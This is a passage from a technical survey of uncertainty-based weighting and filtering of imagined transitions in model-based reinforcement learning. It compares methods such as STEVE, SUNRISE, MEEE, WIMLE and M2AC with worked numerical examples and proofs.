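Suppose that lengths 0, 1 and 2 give mean targets of 10, 12 and 20, with variances of 4, 1 and 16. Their weights are 0.19, 0.76 and 0.05, and the combined target is 12.0. The estimate of 20 has little effect because the ensembles disagree about it.

The rule depends on assumptions that STEVE does not meet. It assumes that each estimate is right on average, but an error shared by all the models biases the estimates without raising their variance. Buckman and colleagues could not find a reliable way to estimate this bias, so they left it out, which they describe as a limitation. They also treated the targets for different lengths as independent, although they all start from the same state and use the same networks. Early tests suggested that this simplification made training much faster and performance slightly worse.

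STEVE uses the variance of the target itself, which is the right quantity to measure. MEEE and WIMLE instead use disagreement about the predicted state or reward, which can be a poor substitute. If the models disagree about how far a robot has moved along an endless flat floor, the weight falls even though the return may be almost the same. The return could depend far more on whether the robot's foot has touched the ground, even if the models disagree only slightly about that.

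STEVE's weights are spread over several estimates of the same value and add up to 1 for each transition, so a transition whose estimates are all poor counts as much as any other. The later methods compare different transitions with each other.

### Weights with a floor of one half

SUNRISE, the method that Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021), in *SUNRISE*, introduced, gives each transition its own weight. It has no dynamics model. Five SAC agents learn from real transitions, and the weight depends on how far their critics disagree about the value of the next state and action:

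$$w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-T\,\bar Q_{\mathrm{std}}(s',a')\big)+0.5$$

Here Q̄_std is the standard deviation of the critics' values, computed with the slowly changing copies that supply the targets. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A standard deviation is never negative, so the sigmoid in this formula is at most 0.5, and the weight lies between 0.5 and 1. The temperature *T* controls how quickly the weight falls as the standard deviation grows. SUNRISE weights only the critic's loss.

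MEEE took over this formula but replaced the critics' disagreement with the variance V̂ of the dynamics models' mean predictions:

$$w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-T\,\hat V(s,a)\big)+0.5,\qquad T=20$$

Using the variance instead of the standard deviation changes the weight considerably. When the standard deviation is 0.1, MEEE, which uses the variance, gives a weight of 0.95. At the same temperature, using the standard deviation would give 0.62.

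Lee and colleagues chose the minimum of 0.5 because they found that training was stable with it. The minimum also suits SUNRISE, where the reward and the next state were observed and only the critics' estimate of the later return is in doubt. In MEEE, the reward and the next state can both be wrong, so there is less reason to guarantee every transition half the maximum weight. Yao and colleagues kept the minimum and suggested that learning something from inaccurate transitions might help the policy generalise.

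The floor has a large effect when most predictions are poor. If ten of 100 imagined transitions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other ninety have one of 3, the ninety uncertain transitions still get 83% of the total weight under MEEE. They get 71% under WIMLE and 1% under pure inverse variance, where the weight is 1/σ².

### Batch inverse variance and WIMLE

Pure inverse-variance weighting has the opposite problem. If the models happen to give nearly identical predictions for one transition, its weight can be thousands of times that of any other. A variance estimated from a few models is often too small by chance. Suppose the predictions of three models are normally distributed with a true variance of 1. In about one case in twenty, their sample variance will be below 0.05, and the weight will be above 20 when it should be 1.

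Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, limited the largest weights by adding a constant ξ to the variance. Their batch inverse-variance weighting, like SUNRISE, works without a dynamics model and uses disagreement among critics. For a batch of transitions with losses ℓ*ᵢ*, the weighted loss is

$$L=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_i[Q]+\xi}$$

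The factor γ² appears because the target multiplies the next state's value by γ. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the loss on roughly the same scale when all the variances rise or fall together. No weight can exceed 1/ξ, and as ξ grows, the weights become more nearly equal.

Kim and colleagues combine this loss with a Gaussian likelihood, in which each critic predicts how noisy its own error is for a given state and action. The likelihood accounts for the environment's randomness and the inverse-variance term for lack of data, with a constant λ balancing the two. This separates the two sources of uncertainty more carefully than a single weight can, but it requires critics that predict variances as well as values.

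Kim and colleagues also tried using the variance of the critics' errors relative to their targets instead of the variance of their values. They multiplied it by a factor that is smaller when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that a few are much larger than the rest, which makes a variance computed from a handful of critics unreliable. With five critics, the factor is 0.67 for normally distributed errors and 0.48 for errors with an excess kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) of 3. A smaller factor gives a higher weight, so heavy tails increase a transition's influence for a given variance. They present the formula as a heuristic.

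WIMLE's formula, 1/(σ + 1), also limits the weight by adding a constant to the denominator. Aghabozorgi and colleagues call this an inverse-variance weight, but their σ is a standard deviation. The formula ranks transitions in the same order as inverse variance would, but it separates them less. For example, a transition with σ = 3 has a weight of 0.25, whereas 1/(σ² + 1) would give it 0.10.

WIMLE's σ includes the environment's randomness, so WIMLE can also give imagined data less weight than equally good real data. Suppose a model has learned a noisy environment perfectly, and the noise gives σ = 1. An imagined transition then has a weight of 0.5, while a real one from the same state and action has a weight of 1, although both are equally good samples. MEEE would give them nearly equal weights because its models' means agree.

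### How many transitions still count

Unequal weights mean that a batch contains less information than its size suggests. The effective batch size measures this:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the targets are equally noisy, a weighted average of *n* targets is as noisy as a plain average of *n*_eff targets. The effective size *n*_eff equals *n* when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest.

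For a batch of four transitions with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 3, WIMLE's weights are 0.91, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.25. The effective batch size is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, which is 6.596 / 1.965 = 3.36. The table compares the formulas, using σ² as the variance in each.

| Formula | Weight at σ = 0.1 | Weight at σ = 1 | Weight at σ = 3 | Effective size of the batch of four |
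|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEEE, *T* = 20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.65 |
| WIMLE | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.36 |
| Inverse variance with ξ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Pure inverse variance | 100 | 1 | 0.11 | 2.02 |

Pure inverse-variance weighting practically reduces the batch to the two transitions with little disagreement. This is a good choice if disagreement accurately reflects the models' error. But if all the models share an error on those two transitions, almost nothing in the batch counteracts it.

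MEEE's weights all lie between 0.5 and 1, so it can't be very selective, however much the models disagree. The effective batch size is at least 89% of the real one, a minimum reached when a third of the transitions have a weight of 1 and the rest 0.5. For a batch of four, this means an effective size of at least 3.56.

With batch inverse variance, a designer can choose the effective size and then find the ξ that produces it. In the example, the effective size is 2.22 with ξ = 0.1, 3.00 with ξ = 1 and 3.80 with ξ = 10. Kim and colleagues search numerically for the ξ that brings the effective size close to 16, or to one less than the batch size if the batch is very small. An effective size of 16 in a batch of 256 would mean much stronger selection than MEEE or WIMLE usually applies. Choosing ξ this way has the advantage of keeping the strength of selection about the same as the critics' disagreement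 changes during training.

### Temperature and scale

Every formula except pure inverse variance contains a constant that determines how much disagreement counts as a lot. In MEEE this constant is the temperature, *T*. With *T* = 20, the weight is halfway between its maximum and minimum at a standard deviation of 0.23, and it falls to 0.51 at a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula therefore acts almost like a switch between full and half weight, and gives nearly the same weight to standard deviations of 1 and 3. With *T* = 1, the halfway point would be at 1.05. Yao and colleagues used *T* = 20 for all four of their tasks and noted that they had not searched carefully for the best setting.

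In WIMLE, the constant is the 1 in the denominator, so a standard deviation of 1 halves the weight. Whether that is reasonable depends on the units of the state and reward. If a change of units made every standard deviation in the table ten times smaller, WIMLE's weights would be 0.99, 0.91 and 0.77, and MEEE's would be 1.00, 0.95 and 0.64. The doubtful transitions would get much more weight even though the models were no more accurate. Pure inverse variance would multiply all the weights by 100 and leave their ratios unchanged.

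The same thing happens when disagreement understates the errors, as it did for the walking robot that Singh examined. If the real error is about 3 but the models' standard deviation is only 0.3, WIMLE assigns a weight of 0.77 when an accurate measure would give 0.25.

The effect of the overall level of the weights also depends on what else is in the batch. If every transition is imagined and has a weight of 0.5, the weights only make the gradient smaller. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it would cancel nearly all of this reduction. In a batch that also contains real transitions with a weight of 1, low weights on the imagined ones shift the balance towards real data. Suppose 5% of a batch is real. If all the imagined transitions have σ = 0.1, WIMLE gives the real ones 5.5% of the total weight. If they all have σ = 3, the real share rises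 to 17%. The critic therefore learns relatively more from real experience when the dynamics models are poor, even if they are equally poor everywhere.

### Sampling in proportion to the weight

An algorithm can also apply a weight by changing how often it draws a transition. Drawing a transition a quarter as often and using its full loss has the same effect, on average, as drawing it at the normal rate and multiplying its loss by 0.25. Weighted sampling spends little computation on low-weight transitions, but it may draw the same few high-confidence transitions repeatedly. It also affects both the actor and the critic when they learn from the same batches.

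LOGO, the offline method for teams of agents that Li and Chen proposed, works this way. Its uncertainty *u* is the distance between two predictions of the next state. A constant *C* limits the resulting score to the range from 0 to *C*, and the probability of drawing a transition from the imagined data is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(C-u_i,\,0,\,C)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(C-u_j,\,0,\,C)\big)}$$

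With *C* = 2 and four transitions whose uncertainties are 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 3, the probabilities are 39%, 39%, 16% and 6%. Because of the exponential, the ratio between two probabilities depends on the difference between the uncertainties, so adding 0.5 to both leaves the ratio unchanged as long as both stay at or below *C*. Because of the clipping, no transition can be more than *e*^*C* times as likely as another (7.4 times here), and transitions with uncertainties of 3 and 300 are equally likely.

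Li and Chen draw uniformly from the recorded data and keep the shares of recorded and imagined data equal. This prevents imagined transitions from dominating, but the weights also can't reduce the imagined share when the model is poor. If every imagined transition has an uncertainty above *C*, they are all equally likely to be drawn, and half of the training data still comes from the model. WIMLE's weights would fall in that situation, and real data would gain influence.

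### Learning the weights from their effect

All these formulas assume that more disagreement makes a transition less useful, but its usefulness also depends on how accurate the critic already is. Early in training, the critic's values may be so wrong that even a rough prediction improves them, but the same prediction could make them worse once they are accurate. *Learning to Reweight Imaginary Transitions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a neural network to choose the weights, in a method called ReW-PE-SAC (reweighted probabilistic-ensemble soft actor-critic).

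The weight network takes as input the state, the action, the standard deviation of the predicted rewards, and the standard deviation of each dimension of the predicted next state. Keeping the dimensions separate lets the network learn which ones matter. The standard deviations are computed from several samples per ensemble member, so they include randomness in the predictions as well as disagreement between members. Huang, Yin and colleagues found that including the state and action produced better weights than the standard deviations alone.

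The network is recurrent, so it processes a rollout one step at a time and carries information forward. This lets it lower a transition's weight when predictions earlier in the rollout were doubtful. It outputs a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the weight is about 0.95 for every transition, so the method begins by giving all the imagined data nearly full weight.

Each round of training has two stages. The first improves the weight network.

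1. The algorithm takes real states and recorded action sequences from the buffer and has the dynamics models predict the resulting transitions.
2. The weight network assigns each imagined transition a weight.
3. The algorithm makes a trial update of the critic and the actor using the weighted imagined data.
4. It measures the losses of the updated critic and actor on real transitions.
5. It calculates how those losses would change if each weight were slightly different, and adjusts the weight network to lower them.

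In the second stage, the algorithm generates new imagined transitions, weights them with the improved network, and trains the critic and actor on them. It also trains both on real transitions, so training continues even if the network assigns weights that are far too low to all the imagined ones.

The calculation in step 5 is an application of the chain rule. Let θ be the critic's parameters, μ the learning rate, and *gᵢ* the gradient of the loss on imagined transition *i*. The trial update is

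$$\theta'=\theta-\mu\sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

Raising *wᵢ* by a small amount moves θ′ in the direction of −μ*gᵢ*. If *g*_real is the gradient of the loss on real data at θ′, the effect on that loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{real}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i}=-\mu\;g_i\cdot g_{\mathrm{real}}$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The derivative is then negative, so a higher weight would lower the loss on real data, and training raises the weight. If the gradients point in opposite directions, training lowers the weight. The actor's loss contributes a second term of the same form. To update the weight network, the algorithm multiplies these derivatives by the derivative of each weight with respect to the network's parameters.

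Suppose the critic has two parameters, with *g*_real = (1, 1) and μ = 0.1. An imagined transition with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 3 with *g*_real, so the derivative is −0.3. Raising its weight by 0.1 would lower the loss on real data by about 0.03. A transition with gradient (2, −3) has a dot product of −1, so its weight should fall. The models might disagree equally about the two transitions, and WIMLE or MEEE would then give them the same weight.

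This method can also detect some errors that all the models share. If every model predicts the same wrong reward, disagreement is zero and the fixed formulas assign full weight. But training on that reward may increase the critic's loss on real transitions from similar situations, and the weight network can then learn to give such predictions a low weight. It can learn this only where the buffer contains such transitions.

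The weights changed during training in a way that a formula based only on disagreement would not reproduce. In a single run on Swimmer, they were low at first, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. Huang, Yin and colleagues attribute the rise to improvement in the dynamics models. They think the weights fell later because the critic kept improving after the models had stopped, so predictions that had once helped became relatively poor. The weights were also lower for later steps of a rollout and for more random actions, as one would expect if they reflect the models' errors.

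To learn the weights, the algorithm has to train another network, make a trial update and differentiate through it. It also needs enough real data to evaluate the imagined data. Results varied widely between runs on Ant and on SlimHumanoid, a simplified human figure. Huang, Yin and colleagues suspect that the buffers held too few real transitions, so the weight network gave too little weight to some accurate predictions. They also suspect that the network's weights were too cautious on HalfCheetah, where the method did worse than the same algorithm without weights.

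The loss on real data is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. The target contains the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, so a low loss means that the critic's values are consistent with each other and with the recorded rewards, but it does not guarantee a better policy. On HalfCheetah, weighting lowered the critic's loss without improving the agent's performance.

Another difficulty is that the real transitions come from the buffer, which mostly records what earlier policies did. An imagined transition is most valuable when it covers something the agent has not yet tried, but learning from it may not lower the loss on old data. Its gradient is then nearly perpendicular to the real gradient, so the weight network gets almost no signal about it. The weight network also learns from recorded action sequences, but later has to weight transitions from a deliberately more random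 version of the current policy. In unfamiliar situations it has to extrapolate, just as the dynamics models do.

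## What a weight can and cannot change

Lowering an imagined transition's weight makes the critic move less towards its target but doesn't change the target. In their WIMLE paper, Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove two lemmas, which show that positive weights leave the critic's best answer unchanged and that suitable weights reduce the noise in it. Both proofs are correct, but neither covers the kind of error that causes model exploitation.

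This example does not come from any of the cited papers. An agent chooses once between actions A and B and the episode ends, so the Bellman target is the predicted reward. Action A is worth 0.8, and the critic has already learnt this. Action B is truly worth 0, but the agent has never tried it, and the agent's three dynamics models predict rewards of 0, 1 and 5. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 2.16, so WIMLE's weight for B is 1/(2.16 + 1) = 0.316.

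### Positive weights leave the minimum in place

Take one state and action, and let *y* be the Bellman target, μ its mean and *q* the critic's estimate. The weight depends only on the state and action, so it is a constant here, and the average weighted loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(y-q)^2\mid s,a\big]=w\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s,a)+(\mu-q)^2\big]$$

The variance doesn't depend on *q*, and the other term is smallest when *q* = μ. Multiplying the whole expression by a positive weight doesn't move that minimum. If the critic can set its value for every state and action separately, it minimises the total loss by setting each one to its own μ, with or without weights. This holds for every new round of targets, so weighting doesn't change the fixed point of repeated training. The argument fails for a weight of zero, because every *q* then gives the same loss.

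μ is the mean of whatever process generated the data. In the proof, that process is the real environment, but the transitions that WIMLE down-weights come from its models. For these transitions, the lemma shows only that weighting preserves the average of the models' predictions.

For action B, the weighted loss is 0.316 × (4.67 + (2 − *q*)²), which is lowest at *q* = 2. If the critic has a separate table entry for each action and is trained only on imagined data for B, its value for B converges to 2 at any positive weight. The policy then picks B and earns 0 instead of 0.8. A reward penalty equal to the disagreement would give B a value of 2 − 2.16 = −0.16, and the policy would keep A.

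Aghabozorgi and colleagues present it as an advantage that weighting leaves the solution unchanged, because weighting then reduces noise in the updates without biasing them. This is right when the targets are correct on average, but otherwise the solution still contains the targets' error.

### Inverse-variance weights reduce noise

The other lemma is a version of the Gauss–Markov theorem, a classical result in statistics. Its simplest case, the rule for combining thermometer readings, has a short proof.

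1. Suppose several independent measurements *yᵢ* are each right on average and have variances σ*ᵢ*². A linear estimate is a sum Σ*aᵢyᵢ*, and it is unbiased if the *aᵢ* add up to 1.
2. Let *aᵢ*\* be the inverse-variance choice, *k*/σ*ᵢ*², with *k* chosen so that they add up to 1. Any other unbiased choice is *aᵢ*\* + *cᵢ*, where the *cᵢ* add up to 0.
3. The variance of that other estimate is

$$\sum_i (a_i^*+c_i)^2\sigma_i^2=\sum_i (a_i^*)^2\sigma_i^2+2k\sum_i c_i+\sum_i c_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

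4. The middle term is zero because the *cᵢ* add up to 0, and the last term can't be negative. So no other choice has a lower variance.

WIMLE's lemma extends this to a linear critic, which multiplies a list of features φ(*s,a*) by a list of parameters θ. Put the features of all the transitions in a matrix Φ and their noise variances on the diagonal of a matrix Σ. A linear estimate of θ is *Ay*, and it is unbiased if *A*Φ is the identity matrix. Weighted least squares with weights 1/σ*ᵢ*² corresponds to

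$$A^*=(\Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}$$

Any other unbiased estimate uses *A*\* + *C* with *C*Φ = 0. The cross terms vanish as before, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Ay)=\mathrm{Cov}(A^*y)+C\,\Sigma\,C^\top$$

The extra term can only add variance. Inverse-variance weights therefore give the most precise linear unbiased estimate of θ, and the critic needs fewer transitions to reach a given accuracy.

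WIMLE's weight, 1/(σ + 1), provides only part of this benefit. For the two thermometers with variances of 1 and 4, it gives relative weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The combined variance is then 1.0, compared with 1.25 for the plain average and 0.8 for the optimal weights.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result, for a whole reinforcement learning problem instead of a single regression, in *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs*. They studied linear Markov decision processes, environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in *d* known features. Their algorithm first learns values with equal weights, then estimates how much the value of the next state varies after each state and action, and learns again with inverse-variance weights. To find a policy within ε of the best, it needs on the order of *d*²*H*³/ε²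 samples, where *H* = 1/(1 − γ) and ε is at most 1/*H*. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer samples in the hardest environments of this kind. The best earlier guarantee needed *H*⁴ instead of *H*³, which is 100 times as many samples when γ = 0.99.

The benefit depends on good variance estimates. In tests on 300 random environments, the algorithm clearly beat equal weights when it used 100,000 samples per state and action to estimate the variance. With 5,000, it did worse than perfect weights. Disagreement among a handful of networks is a much cruder estimate of variance. More importantly, the proof assumes that the algorithm samples from the true environment. These samples are noisy but correct on average, so the theorem does not cover samples from a wrong dynamics model.

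### Errors that do not average to zero

The squared error of the critic's targets splits into noise and squared bias, just as the ensemble's squared error splits into disagreement and the error of the average prediction. If the critic takes one target for B from a randomly chosen model, the bias is 2 and the variance is 4.67, so the expected squared error is 4 + 4.67 = 8.67. Averaging *N* such targets reduces it to 4 + 4.67/*N*, so a thousand imagined transitions remove nearly all the noise but leave the bias at 2.

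The WIMLE lemma on noise assumes that each target's error has zero mean and is independent of the other targets' errors. Model exploitation violates the zero-mean assumption because training pushes the policy toward actions whose predicted values are too high. Independence also fails because the same few models generate all the imagined transitions, so their errors recur across transitions.

Weighting does make the critic's estimate of B steadier. If each unweighted update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards a randomly drawn target, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 2, with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.50. Weighting lowers the standard deviation to 0.27 but leaves the centre at 2.

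Buckman and colleagues started from the same split to derive STEVE's weights, which account only for the noise. Lee and colleagues described the benefit of SUNRISE's weights as a better signal-to-noise ratio, which the theory supports. Aghabozorgi and colleagues went further and described weighting as a way to reduce model bias. Their lemmas do not show this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

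In longer tasks, B's wrong value can also spread at full weight. Suppose an earlier action leads to the choice between A and B, with no reward on the way, and the models agree perfectly about this step, so its weight is 1. With γ = 0.99, its Bellman target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, but the correct target is 0.79. Disagreement about B lowers the weight of B's own transition but not the weights of the transitions that lead to it. Weights based on disagreement among critics, as in SUNRISE, could be lower at the earlier step, provided the critics disagree about B.

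### Where weighting still helps

Weighting can still improve the policy's choice between A and B, in three situations.

Weighting delays the error. Suppose B's entry starts at zero and the step size is still 0.1. After *n* updates, the entry's expected value is 2(1 − 0.9ⁿ) without weights and 2(1 − 0.968ⁿ) with them. It exceeds A's value after 5 unweighted updates or 16 weighted ones.

This delay is useful only if something corrects the error in the meantime. WIMLE updates its critic 10,000 times between retrainings of its models. If fewer than 16 of those updates involve B, the policy still prefers A when the models are retrained. The new data will then correct the models' prediction only if the agent has happened to try B. The Adam optimiser would also cancel most of the delay for a table entry whose transitions all have the same low weight.

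Weighting also gives real data more influence. Suppose the critic trains on equal numbers of real and imagined transitions for B. The real ones have a target of 0 and a weight of 1. Without weights, the estimate is the average of 0 and 2, which is 1.0, and the policy still picks B. With weights it is

$$\frac{1\times 0+0.316\times 2}{1+0.316}=0.48$$

and the policy picks A.

The minimum has moved because the weight also depends on whether the transition is real, whereas the lemma assumes that it depends only on the state and action. Aghabozorgi and colleagues write that their weights never change the Bellman solution, but this is not generally true for batches that mix real and imagined transitions, as WIMLE's do. Changing the solution is useful here because it lets weighting correct an error.

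The size of the correction depends on how much real data there is. The policy stops preferring B once at least 60% of B's transitions are real, or 32% with weights. If only 5% are real, weighting lowers the estimate from 1.90 to 1.71, and the policy still prefers B. The example also overstates the benefit, because the dynamics models train on the same real transitions. Once retrained, they should all predict a reward near 0 for B, which should shrink both the error and the disagreement, so the weight matters mainly before then.

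The remaining benefit comes from sharing parameters. A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each action, so what it learns about one affects its estimates for others. As a simple stand-in, suppose that actions differ only in how much force they apply, and that the critic must be a straight line in the force. Action A uses a force of 0, B uses 2, and a third action, C, uses 1 and is truly worth 0.4. The critic has five trusted transitions with a weight of 1 for each of A and C, and one imagined transition for B with the average target of 2. Least squares gives these values:

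| | A | C | B | The policy picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | A |
| Critic without weights | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Critic with weights | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.48 | A |

The straight line can't fit all three targets, so the weights determine which ones it fits best. The lemma about the unchanged minimum doesn't apply here, because it assumes a critic that can represent any function.

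A more flexible critic loses this benefit. A parabola can pass through 0.8, 0.4 and 2 exactly, whatever the weights, and B's value is 2 again. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for squared loss. If a linear model has more parameters than data points and the data points' feature vectors are linearly independent, training from a given starting point leads to the same solution for any weights that stay positive. Every gradient step adds some combination of these vectors to the parameters, and only one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits all the data, so the weights affect only the route to it. For neural networks, the difference between weighted and unweighted training shrinks towards zero as the width grows. Regularisation can restore the effect of the weights, but only if it is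 strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Experiments with ordinary networks support this. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but with enough further training, the results for most ratios became indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found consistent results on simple two-dimensional data and on photographs in which some classes were rare.

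A critic in reinforcement learning is further from these conditions because its targets keep changing, its buffers refill, and it rarely trains until it fits everything exactly. When the same action has conflicting targets, such as B's real target of 0 and imagined target of 2, no function can fit both, so the weights still matter however large the network is. The advantage from real data is therefore more robust than the one from parameter sharing, which may fade as the critic gets larger or trains longer.

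### What low weights cost

When a transition has a low weight, the critic's value for that action depends more on extrapolation from other actions, which can be less accurate than the model. Suppose C is truly worth 1.2 instead of 0.4, and the three models predict −2, −1 and 3 for B. They disagree as much as before, but their mean is 0, which is B's true value. A line through the trusted values of A and C would reach 1.6 at B. Without weights, the accurate average target pulls the critic's value for B down to 0.80, and the policy picks A, at 0.96. With weights, B stays at 1.22, above A at 0.88 and C at 1.05, so the policy picks B, the worst action. Weighting helped in the earlier case because the true values happened to lie on a straight line.

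Training can fail badly when the critic relies on values it has never learnt. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that start short rollouts from recorded states. The rollouts can reach some states only on their last step. These states appear in the data as next states but never as starting points, so the critic uses their values in its targets without training them. Some of these values are too high by chance, and the policy learns to steer towards those states. In one test on a simulated walker, the critic's values grew exponentially. Predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain this, but they stayed below 10.

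The failure occurred even when Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. Weighting by disagreement would not prevent it, because perfect models agree, so every transition in a deterministic environment would get full weight. A low but positive weight is a milder problem, since the critic still trains on the action, though more slowly. Meanwhile, other targets may rely on its value for that action, which is mostly guesswork.

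*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related problem in networks that predict both a mean and a variance, as MBPO's dynamics models do. Their loss divides the gradient for the mean by the predicted variance. If the variance matches the squared error, a point with an error of 0.1 has a gradient of size 10, and a point with an error of 2 has one of 0.5. The network therefore keeps improving where it is already accurate and neglects the difficult points, as if it rarely saw them. WIMLE's critic avoids this loop because its weights come from the dynamics models, which can improve at B even if the critic gives B little weight. In MEEE, the loop could affect the dynamics models, since they are trained to predict both a mean and a variance.

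Low weights also slow learning about transitions that are random but accurately modeled. Suppose B pays 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and every model predicts these odds correctly. B's true value is 2, which makes it the better action. WIMLE's σ for B is still 2.16 and B's weight is still 0.316, because σ includes the environment's randomness. A tabular critic reaches the right value but needs 16 updates instead of 5 to rank B above A. With the straight-line critic from the table above, weighting now makes the policy choose A and lose 1.2 each time. MEEE would give B full weight.

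Aghabozorgi and colleagues accept that WIMLE down-weights randomness even when its model is perfect, and theory partly supports them. A single sample of a random reward is a less reliable estimate of its average than a single sample of a predictable one, whatever the source of the variance, and the optimal weights that Kitamura and colleagues derived depend on this kind of randomness. But this argument assumes that the critic can represent the true values. If it can't, lower weights make it less accurate in the random parts of the task, which may include the best actions. Down-weighting noisy samples is also less necessary when a model can generate as many samples as the algorithm needs.

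### Guarantees against biased errors

Some weighting methods have guarantees against errors that don't average to zero, but these guarantees limit the damage from a fixed total amount of error. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that repeatedly picks an option from a changing list. Each option has *d* features, its average reward is linear in them, and an adversary can alter the rewards the agent sees. The absolute sizes of the adversary's changes add up to *C* over all *K* rounds.

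The algorithm fits the rewards by weighted regression. Each option has weight *w* = min(1, α/*u*), where *u* measures how unfamiliar its features are and α is a constant. If the adversary changes a reward by *c*, the estimate shifts by at most |*c*| × *w* × *u*, in a suitable measure of distance. Since *w* × *u* is never more than α, changes with a total size of *C* shift the estimate by at most α*C*, however the adversary distributes them.

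With a suitable α, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option is on the order of *d*√*K* + *dC*. Earlier practical methods had *dC*√*K* as the second term. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for *K* = 10,000 and *C* = 10 the loss falls from 1,100*d* to 110*d*. But if every reward is wrong by up to 0.1, *C* can reach 1,000 and the loss is again about 1,100*d*. He et al. treat such a constant error as a special case, and in their bound the loss it causes grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

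B's imagined targets have this kind of constant error, since they are too high by 2 on average however many the models generate. The bandit algorithm also has an advantage over training in imagination, because its bonus for unfamiliar options leads the agent to try them and see a reward from the real environment, even if the adversary has altered it.

Later work extended the approach to settings closer to deep reinforcement learning. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) covers nonlinear functions and tasks with several steps. It treats a model's inability to represent the truth as a form of corruption, so a persistent model error still adds up over time. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) proves similar bounds for agents that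 learn a dynamics model. Its weights apply when the algorithm fits the model to real data, so they protect the model from corrupted records. Weights on the critic's loss serve a different purpose because they apply after the model has made its errors.

In their paper on MEEE, Yao and colleagues write that cautious updates on uncertain transitions "are shown to provide performance guarantee for model-based RL algorithms". The paper gives no theorem or proof of this, and its evidence is learning curves on four simulated robots. MEEE builds on MBPO, but the bound that Janner and colleagues derived for MBPO does not involve weights either.

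The two-action example shows why a general guarantee of this kind is impossible without further assumptions. MEEE gives B its minimum weight, 0.5, but because the critic has a separate entry for each action and only imagined data for B, its value for B still converges to 2. The policy loses 0.8 every time it chooses B, and multiplying all the rewards by 100 would raise the loss to 80. A guarantee would need some limit on the error in the models' average prediction, or some assurance that the agent will collect real data where the models disagree. MEEE encourages the agent to collect such data by adding a bonus for disagreement when it chooses actions in the real environment. That bonus would favour trying B, and the real reward of 0 could then correct the models, but an agent learning offline cannot try B.

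## Discarding doubtful transitions and cutting rollouts short

A filter gives each imagined transition a weight of either one or zero, and *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) describes its own filter this way. In the earlier two-action example, three models predict rewards of 0, 1 and 5 for action B, which is truly worth 0, and any positive weight lets the critic's value for B settle at 2. A filter that rejects B's imagined transitions removes this wrong target but doesn't supply a correct one, so B's value then depends on how the critic was initialized and what it has learned about other actions.

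### What a hard cut-off gains and loses

A filter that rejects every transition with a standard deviation σ above 1.5 counts a transition with σ = 1.49 in full and ignores one with σ = 1.51, while WIMLE would give both a weight of 0.40. Small errors in the disagreement measure therefore have a large effect near the cut-off, but none elsewhere. An advantage of the filter is that it depends only on how transitions rank by disagreement. Filtering on σ² with a cut-off of 2.25 accepts the same transitions, whereas switching from σ to σ² can change a graded weight considerably. A filter can also end a rollout, which avoids spending computation on predictions from a state that may be impossible.

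Discarding transitions does the most harm when they are random but accurately modelled. A low weight only delays learning from them, but a filter based on WIMLE's σ, which includes the environment's randomness, could reject them every time. The filters below avoid most of this problem because they measure how much the ensemble members' predictions differ.

### Keeping a fixed share of each batch

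Pan and colleagues' method, masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC), adds a filter to MBPO. It runs a batch of rollouts in parallel, ranks the transitions at each step by an uncertainty score, and keeps a preset share of them, starting with the lowest scores. It keeps half the transitions in one-step rollouts. For rollouts of *H* steps, the share at step *h*, counting from 0, is (*H* − *h*)/(2(*H* + 1)). With *H* = 10, M2AC keeps 45% of the transitions at the first step and 5% at the last.

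The score compares the member *k* that made the prediction with a single Gaussian that merges all the other members:

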